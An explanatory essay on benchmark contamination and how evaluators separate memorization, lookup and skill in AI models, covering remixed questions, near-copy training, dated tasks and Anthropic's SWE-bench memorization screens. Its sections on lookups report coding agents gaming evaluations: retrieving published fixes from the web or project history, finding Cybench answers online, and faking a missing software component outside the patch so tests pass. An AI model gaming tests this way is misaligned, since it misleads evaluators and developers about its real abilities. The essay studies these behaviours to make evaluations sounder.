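To see whether contamination had raised Claude's score, Anthropic made a "remix" of 100 questions by hand, altering the question or the chart so that the correct answer changed. For example, a question might ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the changed questions than on the originals. Anthropic concludes that contamination probably did not contribute much to Claude's score.

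This is the clearest case of exposure without a measurable benefit, because Anthropic found the answers in the data rather than inferring exposure from the model's behavior. The finding covers only Anthropic's data, so nobody outside Google and OpenAI knows whether the other two models had seen the same material.

A small benefit from memory could still have gone undetected. If a model answers about 85% of each set correctly and the results are independent, the difference between two sets of 100 questions has a margin of error of around 10 points. All three models did better on the remix, so the new questions may also have been slightly easier, which could have hidden a few points of benefit from memory. Anthropic could have checked for this by changing questions about charts published after the training data ended.

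The missing images may also explain part of the result. A model can use a remembered answer only if it can tell which chart the answer belongs to, and many charts could prompt similarly worded questions. The same amount of leaked material might have helped more on a text-only benchmark.

Anthropic could not run this test on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images from sources such as university exams and textbooks. It found a large fraction of the images in its training data, but saw no easy way to write equally difficult variants of most questions. It therefore left the benchmark out of the report.

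### Practice on near-copies

GSM1k and the remix both keep the style of the original benchmark. A model trained heavily on that style could do well on both the old and the new questions without being equally good at anything else. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examines how this can happen.

Researchers searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", which are texts that share few words with a benchmark task but contain the same problem, a more general version of it, or the idea needed to solve it. One exercise from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, is to turn nested lists into a single list. The search found a differently written function that does this.

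The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, picked out the closest matches to each task and had a language model judge them. They searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the pretraining data. Even so, they found at least one near-copy for every MBPP task and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best of the filters that developers commonly use removed only 6.5% of the near-copies of CodeForces problems, and all the filters together removed only 0.57% of those for MBPP.

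Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect of such material. They trained Olmo 3 further on exact copies or near-copies of half of a benchmark's tasks, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. They tested it on both halves, and on a related benchmark to see how far any improvement extended. The table shows two of the benchmarks. MuSR consists of reasoning problems in story form, and its related benchmark is TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. The related benchmark for MBPP is HumanEval.

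| Extra training | Half with copies in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: near-copies | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: near-copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training a model on near-copies of half the MuSR problems raised its accuracy on the other half by 22 points. The model had not trained on copies of the second half, so it must have learned something about how to solve problems of this type.

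Suppose an evaluator suspects contamination and rewrites the MuSR problems. The rewritten problems are of the same type, so the model would probably score about 88% on both versions, although it scored only 66% before the extra training. The rewriting test would correctly show that the model had not memorized the answers, but not that its skill might be limited to MuSR-style problems.

By contrast, exact copies of MBPP tasks raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied tasks but by only 2.4 points on the others. A test with new tasks would easily detect this kind of gain.

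It is unclear how narrow the skill is. Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR result "shallow generalization" because accuracy on TrueDetective didn't rise. But Olmo 3 scored barely above the 24% expected from guessing on TrueDetective, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement. Training on near-copies of MBPP tasks raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score, which looks like a broader improvement at short Python exercises. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on near-copies barely helped and in one version hurt performance.

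The researchers also tested a more realistic amount of near-copied data. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are near-copies of any given MBPP task, and mixed near-copies of problems from half of MuSR into ordinary training data at that rate. After ten passes over the data, three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, the gap was partly due to the model trained on clean data getting worse during training. Although the rate for each problem was low, the researchers copied 125 problems at once, so near-copies made up 5% of the data. They also found no near-copies of MuSR problems in Olmo 3's real training data.

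Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside the main benchmark, a related one on which the model scores well above chance. If only one score rises, the skill is probably narrow. Whether that matters depends on the use. A company that needs short Python functions is no worse off if its model learned to write them by practicing on similar ones.

### Rewritten tasks for coding agents

Real bugs are harder to rewrite than arithmetic problems. An evaluator can easily change 16 eggs to 20 in a word problem, but would have to change Django's code to give a Django bug a different fix. Most rewritten coding benchmarks therefore change the instructions and keep the code.

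*SWE Atlas* (2026) uses new, deliberately less detailed task instructions written by experts, but the reference solutions for its code-restructuring tasks are still in the projects' public histories. In its test-writing tasks, successful agents typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference solution, so they were not reciting it. Dan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, whose rules stop agents from looking up fixes during a run but not from remembering them.

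*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) presents a larger example, BOBA-Bench, which is based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its 5,600 requests, mainly from tests that the projects' developers had added. The requests come in chains of 20, and each one builds on the code the agent left after the previous one. Although the requests are newly written, the changes they describe are already public.

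The chains give a partial check on whether agents rely on code they remember. An agent can attempt the same request on the developers' code, which it may have seen, or on code it wrote for the earlier requests. When the earlier work had passed all its tests, Claude Fable 5 completed 95.1% of requests on the developers' code and 92.8% on its own. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 96.5% and 95.9%. So the agents didn't depend much on having the developers' exact code. The comparison can't fully separate memory from skill, because an agent's own code may include passages it remembers from the original.

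### Benchmarks with dated tasks

Evaluators can keep collecting new tasks instead of rewriting old ones. *SWE-rebench* (2025) automates this for coding agents by turning recent bug reports and their fixes into tasks. It gives every model the same simple agent program and runs each model five times. By June 2026, its public collection had grown to 860 Python tasks, sorted by month (Andriushchenko, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, 2026).

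A task is new only for models whose training data ended before the task appeared. A bug from February 2026 is a fair test for a model trained on data up to 2025, but a model trained in autumn 2026 may have had the fix in its training data. The evaluator therefore has to choose which months' tasks to use for each model, which makes it harder to compare models.

The monthly sets also tend to be small. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* gives the results for February 2026, when the set had 57 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 came sixth with 60.9%, a difference of two or three tasks.

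On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, 15.5 points more than on the February tasks. The two benchmarks use different projects and agent programs, and many SWE-bench Verified tasks are small, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of exposure. The February score also has a margin of error of about 12 points because it is based on only 57 tasks.

Comparing two models with different training cutoffs would give a better estimate. Suppose model A's training data ends in June and model B's in December. On tasks from September, A solves 50% and B 62%. On tasks from the following February, which neither has seen, A solves 45% and B 52%. B's lead is 12 points where it may have seen the fixes and 7 where it can't have, so exposure would account for about 5 points. A difference in difficulty between the two months' tasks wouldn't change this estimate, as long as it affected both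 models equally.

Evaluators can also use problem dates to check whether a model's performance drops suddenly at its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark introduced in 2024, records when each of its programming contest problems was published. Jain, Han and colleagues found that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems from the practice site LeetCode if they dated from September 2023 or later. Its results on problems from other sites changed much more smoothly. Difficulty could explain the drop only if LeetCode's problems became harder at exactly that time, so exposure to the older problems during training is the more likely explanation.

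A new task can still come from a project the model knows well. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) compared recent issues from the 12 projects in SWE-bench with recent issues from other projects. The best system solved 22.96% of the issues from the SWE-bench projects and 18.89% of the others, even though the other projects had less than a third as much code on average. Familiarity with the 12 projects could explain the difference, but so could the agent programs, which developers often tune on SWE-bench tasks, according to SWE-rebench. The models tested are also long out of date.

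More recent results show that models can also score highly on new tasks. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on March 21 and 22, after Claude Mythos Preview's training data ended. Anthropic reports that the model scored 97.6% on the six problems, averaged over ten attempts at each, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Three AI models graded the proofs, two of them Anthropic's own, and the lowest grade counted. Six problems are a small sample, and they may resemble older ones, but the model could not have memorized their solutions.

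The same approach could test OpenAI's claim, made when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects how much of it the models had seen. If exposure were the main cause of that progress, a newer model's lead over an older one should be much smaller on bugs that neither has seen than on the benchmark.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Someone may have already published a solution to a post-cutoff task in another form, such as a fix for the same bug in a related project. This is very unlikely for a problem that experts have tried and failed to solve for decades.

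The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was such a problem. It concerns polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes, in any number of dimensions. The conjecture stated that the shortest walk along the edges from one corner to another never needs more steps than some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions, so the number of steps cannot grow exponentially. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof found by its AI, which the mathematician Gil Kalai discussed in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026). The proof was verified in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, had counted the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in her field.

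The AI could not have recalled this answer, because no one had found it before. In the Bayes calculation, the prior probability of memorization is practically zero, and no success can raise it. The AI may well have remembered useful methods from earlier work, such as Francisco Santos's 2010 disproof of a stricter version of the conjecture. But mathematicians had the same methods and had not found the disproof, so the decisive part was new.

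Results like this prove that an AI system can solve a very hard problem without having seen the solution. They don't give a success rate, because companies announce the problems their systems solve and seldom list their failures. To measure a rate, an evaluator would have to choose a list of open problems in advance and report every outcome. A mathematical discovery also doesn't show how a coding agent fixed a particular Django bug, since a system that can derive a fix may still recall it instead.

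The problem also has to be truly unsolved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. His site had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search. An obscure paper could also have been in a model's training data, so even a complete proof of such a problem might come from memory. The Hirsch conjecture is a much safer test because many specialists were working on it and would almost certainly have known of an earlier solution.

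## Answers looked up during the task

A coding agent can succeed by finding an existing solution, as GPT-5 did on the Erdős problems. If it has internet access, or if its copy of the project includes later changes, it may find the developers' fix during the run and copy it. Lookup is therefore a third explanation for a first-attempt success, besides memory and skill. A model that has to answer from the prompt alone can't look anything up.

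An agent that looks up the published fix may also list folders, read files and run tests, both before and after finding it. A count of exploratory actions would include reading the fix itself. Extensive exploration therefore does not prove that the agent worked out the patch on its own. An evaluator has to check what the agent read, which is easier than detecting recall because a lookup usually leaves a record in the trajectory.

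The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, points out that agents can find answers during a run even if the benchmark is newer than the model. Fixes for tasks that appeared after the model's training cutoff may already be online when the evaluation takes place.

### What CAISI found in its own evaluations

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI searched its records of past evaluations. They call it "solution contamination" when a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution. An AI tool flagged suspicious runs, and people checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

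Solution contamination led to success in 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install the software they needed. In two runs, OpenAI's o3 read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix, then solved the task. Claude Opus 4 came across later changes in some projects' histories, but CAISI found no case in which it viewed the actual fix for its task.

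The rate was 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string. GPT-5 succeeded three times and o3 once by finding the string or a guide to the challenge online. CAISI treats both percentages as lower bounds because its tool may have missed some cases. CAISI also found that failed attempts to take shortcuts were much more common than successful ones.

### Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8

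A 2026 study by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, found far more lookups with a newer model. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how an AI auditor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro to judge whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The auditor saw the task and the full trajectory, but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's own history.

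Cursor then removed the history and allowed internet access only to sites that supply software packages. The table shows scores before and after these changes. SWE-bench Multilingual is a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Normal access | Restricted access | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
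| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro, so looking up answers seems to have contributed little to its scores, even though the same information was available.

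Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it competes with other developers of coding models and its post recommends evaluations built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. However, the largest fall was for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, so the company didn't report only favorable results. The post gives no error rate for the auditor, which is a bigger weakness. Agents also attempted more lookups when Cursor prompted them to keep working without stopping.

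In one case, an agent was asked to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its system, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the published fix.

### Why most of the retrieved successes survived

Claude Opus 4.8 did not need every fix it retrieved. With normal access, it solved about 637 of the 731 tasks and retrieved a fix in 63% of those successes, or about 401. Losing all of those would have left 236 successes, or 32% of the tasks. With restricted access, it still solved 73%, or about 534 tasks, a net loss of only about 103.

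If all of these losses were on tasks where the agent had retrieved the fix, it lost about 26% of its retrieved successes and kept the other 74%. This estimate is rough because results vary between runs and restricting the internet also removes legitimate help such as documentation. An agent may look up an answer simply because that is quicker than deriving it.

Dan and colleagues found a similar proportion while repairing SWE-bench Pro. On 351 of the tasks it solved, a frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or 68%. Some of the other 114 might have failed on a rerun even with GitHub available, although a copied reference solution should rarely fail.

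The 74% and 68% figures show how often an agent succeeds without looking up the fix. They don't separate skill from memorization, because an agent that can't look up a fix may still reproduce one it saw in training.

In other cases, models rarely pass once they can't look up the answer. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, studied a task that required agents to reconstruct a technical description of an industrial robot. Three models had passed by retrieving an existing description. With the internet blocked, each model got three new attempts, and only Claude Fable 5 passed, once. That pass proves that the task can be solved without a lookup, but these models can do so far less often than their earlier passes suggested.

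### Why the rate differs so much between studies

CAISI's 0.1% and Cursor's 63% can't be compared directly because CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, Cursor's is a share of successes, and the two used different benchmarks, models and instructions. But other studies also found large differences between models.

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI used language models to audit 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it had done so deliberately, and that this was relevant to its grade. One of the most common violations was finding the reference solution in a project's history. To check the audit, two of the researchers labeled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the audit gave the same label for all 31.

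Luo and colleagues compared Anthropic's models on a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks and found violations on 24% of them for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for the later Claude Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The newest models may be less inclined to look for existing answers. The drops could also come from a change in set-up, because the researchers did not give every model the same access to the internet and project history.

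Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had a violation on 12 of the 13. Lookups may therefore have helped Fable 5 pass tasks that Fable 5.1 could not solve without them.

In Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the developers' fix from GitHub in 71% of early runs on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked all network access except to the model. Claude Opus 5.5 then solved 422 of 447 tasks, or 94%, so a very high score on this benchmark doesn't require internet access.

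*GameLogicBench* makes a more direct comparison by running each of five agent set-ups with the network open and closed. With it open, four of the five retrieved the original source code on tasks drawn from existing projects. The paper reports that all four also scored higher with the network open.

### Agents that ignored the answer

Having access to an answer doesn't help an agent that ignores it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues placed complete solutions in the agents' environments. For SWE-bench Verified, they put the solution in the agent's working folder, in a file whose name made its purpose obvious. They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training.

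The study counted a solution as "discovered" if the output of one of the agent's commands revealed it, for example by listing its file, and as "interacted with" if the agent ran a command that referred to it, for example to open the file. On SWE-bench, agents discovered the solution in 53.4% to 98.2% of runs, depending on the model, but interacted with it in only 5.9% to 17.4%.

The solutions barely raised gpt-oss-120b's pass rate, from 45.9% to 46.9%, although it interacted with the solution in 17.4% of runs. If it had passed all of those runs, and would otherwise have passed them at its usual rate, the gain would have been about 9 points. The gain may have been smaller partly because any command naming the file counted as an interaction, even if the agent didn't use the file's contents. The agent may also have interacted more often on tasks it would have solved anyway.

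The agents did not ignore the solutions out of suspicion. Another language model examined their written reasoning in runs where they had found the solution but not used it, and it identified no case in which an agent avoided the file as a possible trap. In most of these runs, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. When Engländer and colleagues put the solution directly into the prompt for another benchmark, the agents used it, so they could understand it.

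These results may not apply to stronger models. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased its interaction rate on SWE-bench from 0.8% to 17.4%. Engländer and colleagues also tested whether agents would use an answer they came across unexpectedly, whereas in Cursor's study Claude Opus 4.8 often went looking for a fix.

The same caution applies to agents that search the web for answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The agent was correct 87.3% of the time overall, and 97.5% of the time when it retrieved a page containing both the question and the answer. When it found the question's text or source without the answer, it was correct only 61.7% of the time. The questions in these groups may differ in difficulty, but finding benchmark material didn't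 guarantee a correct answer. They estimate that lookups raised scores by up to 4% across the study's six benchmarks.

An evaluator who attributes a success to lookup needs evidence that the agent opened the answer and that its patch depends on it. For example, the patch might copy an arbitrary detail that appears nowhere else in the task. Finding out whether the agent needed the answer requires new attempts without access to it.

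### SWE-Bench Pro V2 and its locked protocol

Blocking one source of answers may not stop agents from looking them up. When Luo and colleagues removed a solution from one task's project history, a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the agent's environment, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs a public comparison of AI models, also saw agents find existing fixes on SWE-bench Pro and blocked the sources it knew of. It warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that these changes may not stop more powerful models.

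For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, released in October 2026, Dan and colleagues took a stricter approach, repairing 391 of the original 731 tasks and retiring 89, which left 642. To check corrected instructions, engineers had a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution write a fix from the new text. The correction went into the benchmark only if that fix passed the hidden tests.

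The new version also has a "locked protocol", under which the agent can connect only to the model that runs it. The agent's copy of the project no longer includes the commit that fixed the bug. After the run, the evaluators apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project and test it there. This step turned out to be necessary because some agents that couldn't download a software component made a fake one outside their patch. Their solutions passed the tests in their workspaces but failed in the fresh copy.

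With the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the project they were working on. Under the locked protocol, the same model solved 99.4% of the tasks. Comparing that score with scores on the original benchmark would not isolate the effect of lookups, because the repairs also made some previously impossible tasks solvable.

The protocol doesn't prevent recall, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, so the 99.4% may still include fixes that Claude Opus 5 remembered.

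## How developers screen scores for memorization

To limit the effect of recall, developers can remove benchmark material from the training data. They can also inspect the model's solutions and recompute the score without the tasks it may have memorized. Anthropic does both and describes its methods in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

### Filtering the training data

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used three filters:

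- It searched for exact copies of benchmark questions with their answers, and dropped any document containing at least five such pairs.
- For longer tasks, it compared sequences of 20 consecutive tokens and dropped documents that overlapped with a benchmark by more than 40%.
- It dropped documents marked with a canary string.

Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for fragments of each benchmark. They found little contamination for many benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions.

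A reworded document can easily pass the second filter. If someone changes one token in every 30, only 10 of every 30 sequences stay intact, so the overlap drops to 33%. The document then stays in the training data, where it can still raise the score, as Yang and colleagues showed. The filters also do little to catch old bug fixes, since a copy of Django's finished code would probably pass all three.

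An answer that doesn't follow from the written work can reveal what the filters missed. On the AIME problem where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the correct answer, 237, after a faulty calculation, the model had correctly counted 27,904 subsets, then subtracted one for an empty set that its formula already excluded. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The model could have recalled the answer, or it could have simplified its earlier count internally, since 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128 and 109 + 128 = 237. The AIME material that Anthropic found in the training data makes recall more likely. This check can't detect memorization when the model also reasons correctly.

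### The screen for Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. To check whether memorization explained the improvement, Anthropic ran two detectors on every attempt by the new model and by older Claude models.

The first detector, an auditor based on Claude, compares each patch with the gold patch and assigns a probability of memorization between 0 and 1. Signs of memorization include code copied word for word where other approaches exist, and comments with the same distinctive wording. The auditor is instructed to discount overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. The second detector is a fixed rule that flags patches with many copied comments.

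If either detector flags any attempt by any model, the screen removes the task for all models. Anthropic recomputed the scores at every threshold for the auditor's probability. At its reference threshold of 0.7, the screen removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and the lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column of the table subtracts 3.5 points from each original lead.

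| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead in points | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold, although the results became unstable at the strictest ones, where fewer than about 30 tasks remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement.

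One pattern in the results does suggest memorization. As the filter loosened and flagged tasks returned, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same while the older models' rates fell. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder flagged tasks, which the older models didn't solve on their own.

As a rough estimate, if the screen removed 12% of SWE-bench Verified and narrowed the lead by the full 3.5 points, Mythos Preview's lead would be about 39 points on the removed tasks and 9.6 on the rest. Some difference would arise even without memorization, because a patch that resembles the gold patch usually passes, so the auditor tends to flag tasks that a model solved. But if the removed tasks were a random selection of Mythos Preview's successes, its lead on them would be only about 14 points, assuming it solved every task Opus 4.6 did.

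Removing every task flagged for any model has drawbacks too. Anthropic calls this conservative against Mythos Preview, because it also removes tasks that only an older model may have memorized. But removing such a task can increase Mythos Preview's lead if only the older model solved it. Combining flags also increases false positives. If three models make five attempts each, and the auditor wrongly flags 1% of derived patches, with independent errors, it will flag about 14% of tasks even if no model has memorized anything. The real figure would be lower because a model's attempts resemble each other. The 8% to 15% of tasks removed is therefore not an estimate of how many tasks the models had memorized.

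### A simulation of an imperfect detector

The essay *Anthropic's Argument for Mythos SWE-bench improvement contains a fatal error* objects that an imperfect detector can give stable results even when the entire gain comes from memorization. It supports this with a simulation whose code is public.

The code by kmdupr33 in *anthropic-error* simulates Opus 4.6 and Mythos on 500 imaginary tasks. Opus solves about 80% of them, and each task gets a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9, unrelated to whether Opus solves it. Mythos has the same results and scores, except that it also solves about half of the tasks Opus fails. These extra successes represent memorized solutions, so the code raises their scores by 0.1 to 0.65, up to a maximum of 0.9. Mythos solves about 90% of the tasks, and its whole lead comes from memorization, yet the lead barely changes as the filter becomes stricter.

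This result depends largely on how the simulation filters tasks. It filters each model by that model's own scores, while Anthropic removes a flagged task for every model. Suppose a perfect filter removes the 50 tasks that the simulated Mythos memorized. Mythos then has 400 successes on 450 tasks, or 89%. Opus, with no flags of its own, still has 400 successes on 500 tasks, or 80%. Most of the lead survives because the two models are now scored on different sets of tasks. Under Anthropic's rule, both would have 400 successes on 450 tasks, and the lead would disappear.

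The table shows the expected lead under each rule, calculated from the probabilities in the code.

| Threshold | Each model filtered by its own scores | Flagged tasks removed for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no filter) | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

The simulation therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's result could come entirely from memory. With Anthropic's rule, the simulation's partly accurate detector would cut the lead by more than half at 0.7, but it would also remove 28% of the tasks.

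The objection is still correct. If the detector gave memorized solutions the same scores as any others, the lead would average 10 points at every threshold, even with Anthropic's rule. Trying many thresholds shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on which threshold is used, but it can't show that the detector can identify memorization.

The published figures allow an estimate of the minimum share of memorized tasks the screen must have missed if memorization explains Mythos Preview's whole lead over Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, that lead is equivalent to about 66 of the 500 tasks. If the screen removed 15% of the benchmark, 425 tasks remain, and the 9.6-point lead on those is equivalent to about 41 tasks. The screen therefore removed about 25 of the 66, ignoring any flagged tasks that only Opus 4.6 solved. For memorization to explain the whole lead, the screen must have missed at least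 62% of the memorized tasks that gave Mythos Preview its advantage. The same calculation gives at least 73% for SWE-bench Pro and 54% for SWE-bench Multilingual.

Miss rates this high are possible because the auditor compares patches, so it could easily miss a model that remembers only the name `edit_only` and writes its own code around it. Even if the screen caught half of the memorized tasks and flagged no others, memory could account for about 50 of the 66 tasks. The estimate depends on the detector's error rates, and Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect without giving any.

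### Evidence from private benchmarks

Anthropic also argues that Mythos Preview improved on internal coding benchmarks that are in no training data, but it gives no scores from them. Improvement on private tasks is good evidence that a model has become more skilled, though it doesn't show that the whole gain on a public benchmark comes from skill. If Mythos Preview led by 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 9 on equally difficult private tasks, about 4 points of its SWE-bench lead could still come from memorization.

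Later system cards include scores from benchmarks that other companies keep private. In June 2026, Anthropic reported results on RiemannBench, a set of 25 research-level mathematics problems from Surge AI. Mythos Preview scored 43% and Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than Opus 4.6, scored 34%. The difference is about two problems, and mathematics scores are only indirect evidence about coding.

CursorBench, which Cursor builds from real use of its product and runs itself, gives more direct evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a score of 61.2% on CursorBench, 12.2 points higher than Sonnet 4.6. On the public SWE-bench Pro, the model scored 63.2%, a gain of only 5.1 points. If the gains came mainly from memorized public fixes, the larger gain should have been on SWE-bench Pro. However, a point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on the other, and these results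 are for Sonnet 5 rather than Mythos Preview.

The most useful design keeps part of a single benchmark private. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Sonnet 5 scored 8.9% on the public tasks and 5.8% on a set that the legal AI company Harvey had held back, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.0% and 5.4%. Sonnet 5 led by 0.9 points on the public tasks and 0.4 points on the private ones. Both leads are too small to reveal much about exposure, but the same comparison on a coding benchmark would test Anthropic's argument directly.

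### Comparing patches line by line

*SWE Atlas* used a simpler screen on its code-restructuring tasks in May 2026. For each successful patch, the researchers collected the lines that the agent had added and compared them with those in the gold patch. The Jaccard similarity of the two sets is

J = number of lines in both patches / number of different lines in the two patches combined

The overlap between the lines added by a successful patch and those added by the gold patch is scored from 0, if they share no lines, to 1, if the two sets are identical. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. The researchers concluded that successful patches share "roughly a third to half" of their added lines with the gold patch, and that the agents wrote the rest independently. They added that this doesn't rule out memorization.

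This conclusion understates the overlap. If two patches are equally long, they share 2J/(1 + J) of their lines, so the averages correspond to about 68% for Opus 4.6 and 52% for GPT-5.4. For the test-writing tasks, where J was 0.08 to 0.11, the share is about 15% to 20%.

High overlap can occur without memorization. Restructuring often means moving existing code, so two programmers working independently would add many of the same lines. 64% of these tasks also specify names and functions that the new code must provide. An average can also hide a group of copied patches. If 40% of the patches were exact copies and the rest had a similarity of 0.18, the average would still be 0.51. The number of patches with a similarity close to 1 would be more informative than the average.

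Line similarity is almost useless for very short fixes. A model that repairs Django's username checks by changing only the end of the search pattern, as the developers did, gets a similarity of 1, while a model that uses the pattern Grosse proposed gets 0. Both fixes work, and you can't tell from either score whether the model remembered anything. The auditor is told to discount obvious overlap, which avoids a false accusation here, but the auditor would also miss a model that did recall the fix.

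### Answering without tools

Anthropic suspected that leaked answers to BrowseComp, which asks agents to find obscure information online, had entered the training data. To estimate memorization, it had Mythos Preview answer with no web access and no separate reasoning stage. The model got 24.0% right, compared with 86.9% under normal conditions. Some of these responses contained thousands of tokens of deduction. Among responses of at most 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorization.

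Some of those correct answers probably came from general knowledge, so the true rate could be well below 15.1%. It could also be higher, because a model might fail to recall an answer when asked directly but recognize it when a search brings it up.

### What removing a task assumes

When a screen flags a success, an evaluator can keep it, remove the task or mark the answer wrong. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks and the screen flags 10 of those successes.

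| Treatment of the 10 flagged tasks | Score | Assumed clean success rate on them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them as successes | 80.0% | 100% |
| Remove them | 77.8% | 77.8%, the same as on the other tasks |
| Mark them wrong | 70.0% | 0% |

Anthropic removes flagged tasks from SWE-bench. On Humanity's Last Exam, it marks an answer wrong if a reviewing model finds that the agent retrieved it from a source about the exam and a further check confirms this. Removing tasks leaves an accurate score only if the model would have solved the flagged tasks without memorization as often as it solved the others. The score is too low if the flagged tasks are mostly easy, and too high if they are mostly hard.

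Short, conventional fixes are common in SWE-bench Verified, easy to solve, and likely to match the gold patch. The next table shows a screen applied to two invented models. The screen wrongly flags 60 short fixes that both models solved without memorization, and correctly flags 10 hard tasks that the newer model solved from memory and the older model did not solve.

| Tasks counted | Older model | Newer model | Lead in points |
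|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 375 (75.0%) | 458 (91.6%) | 16.6 |
| 440, without the 60 short fixes | 315 (71.6%) | 398 (90.5%) | 18.9 |
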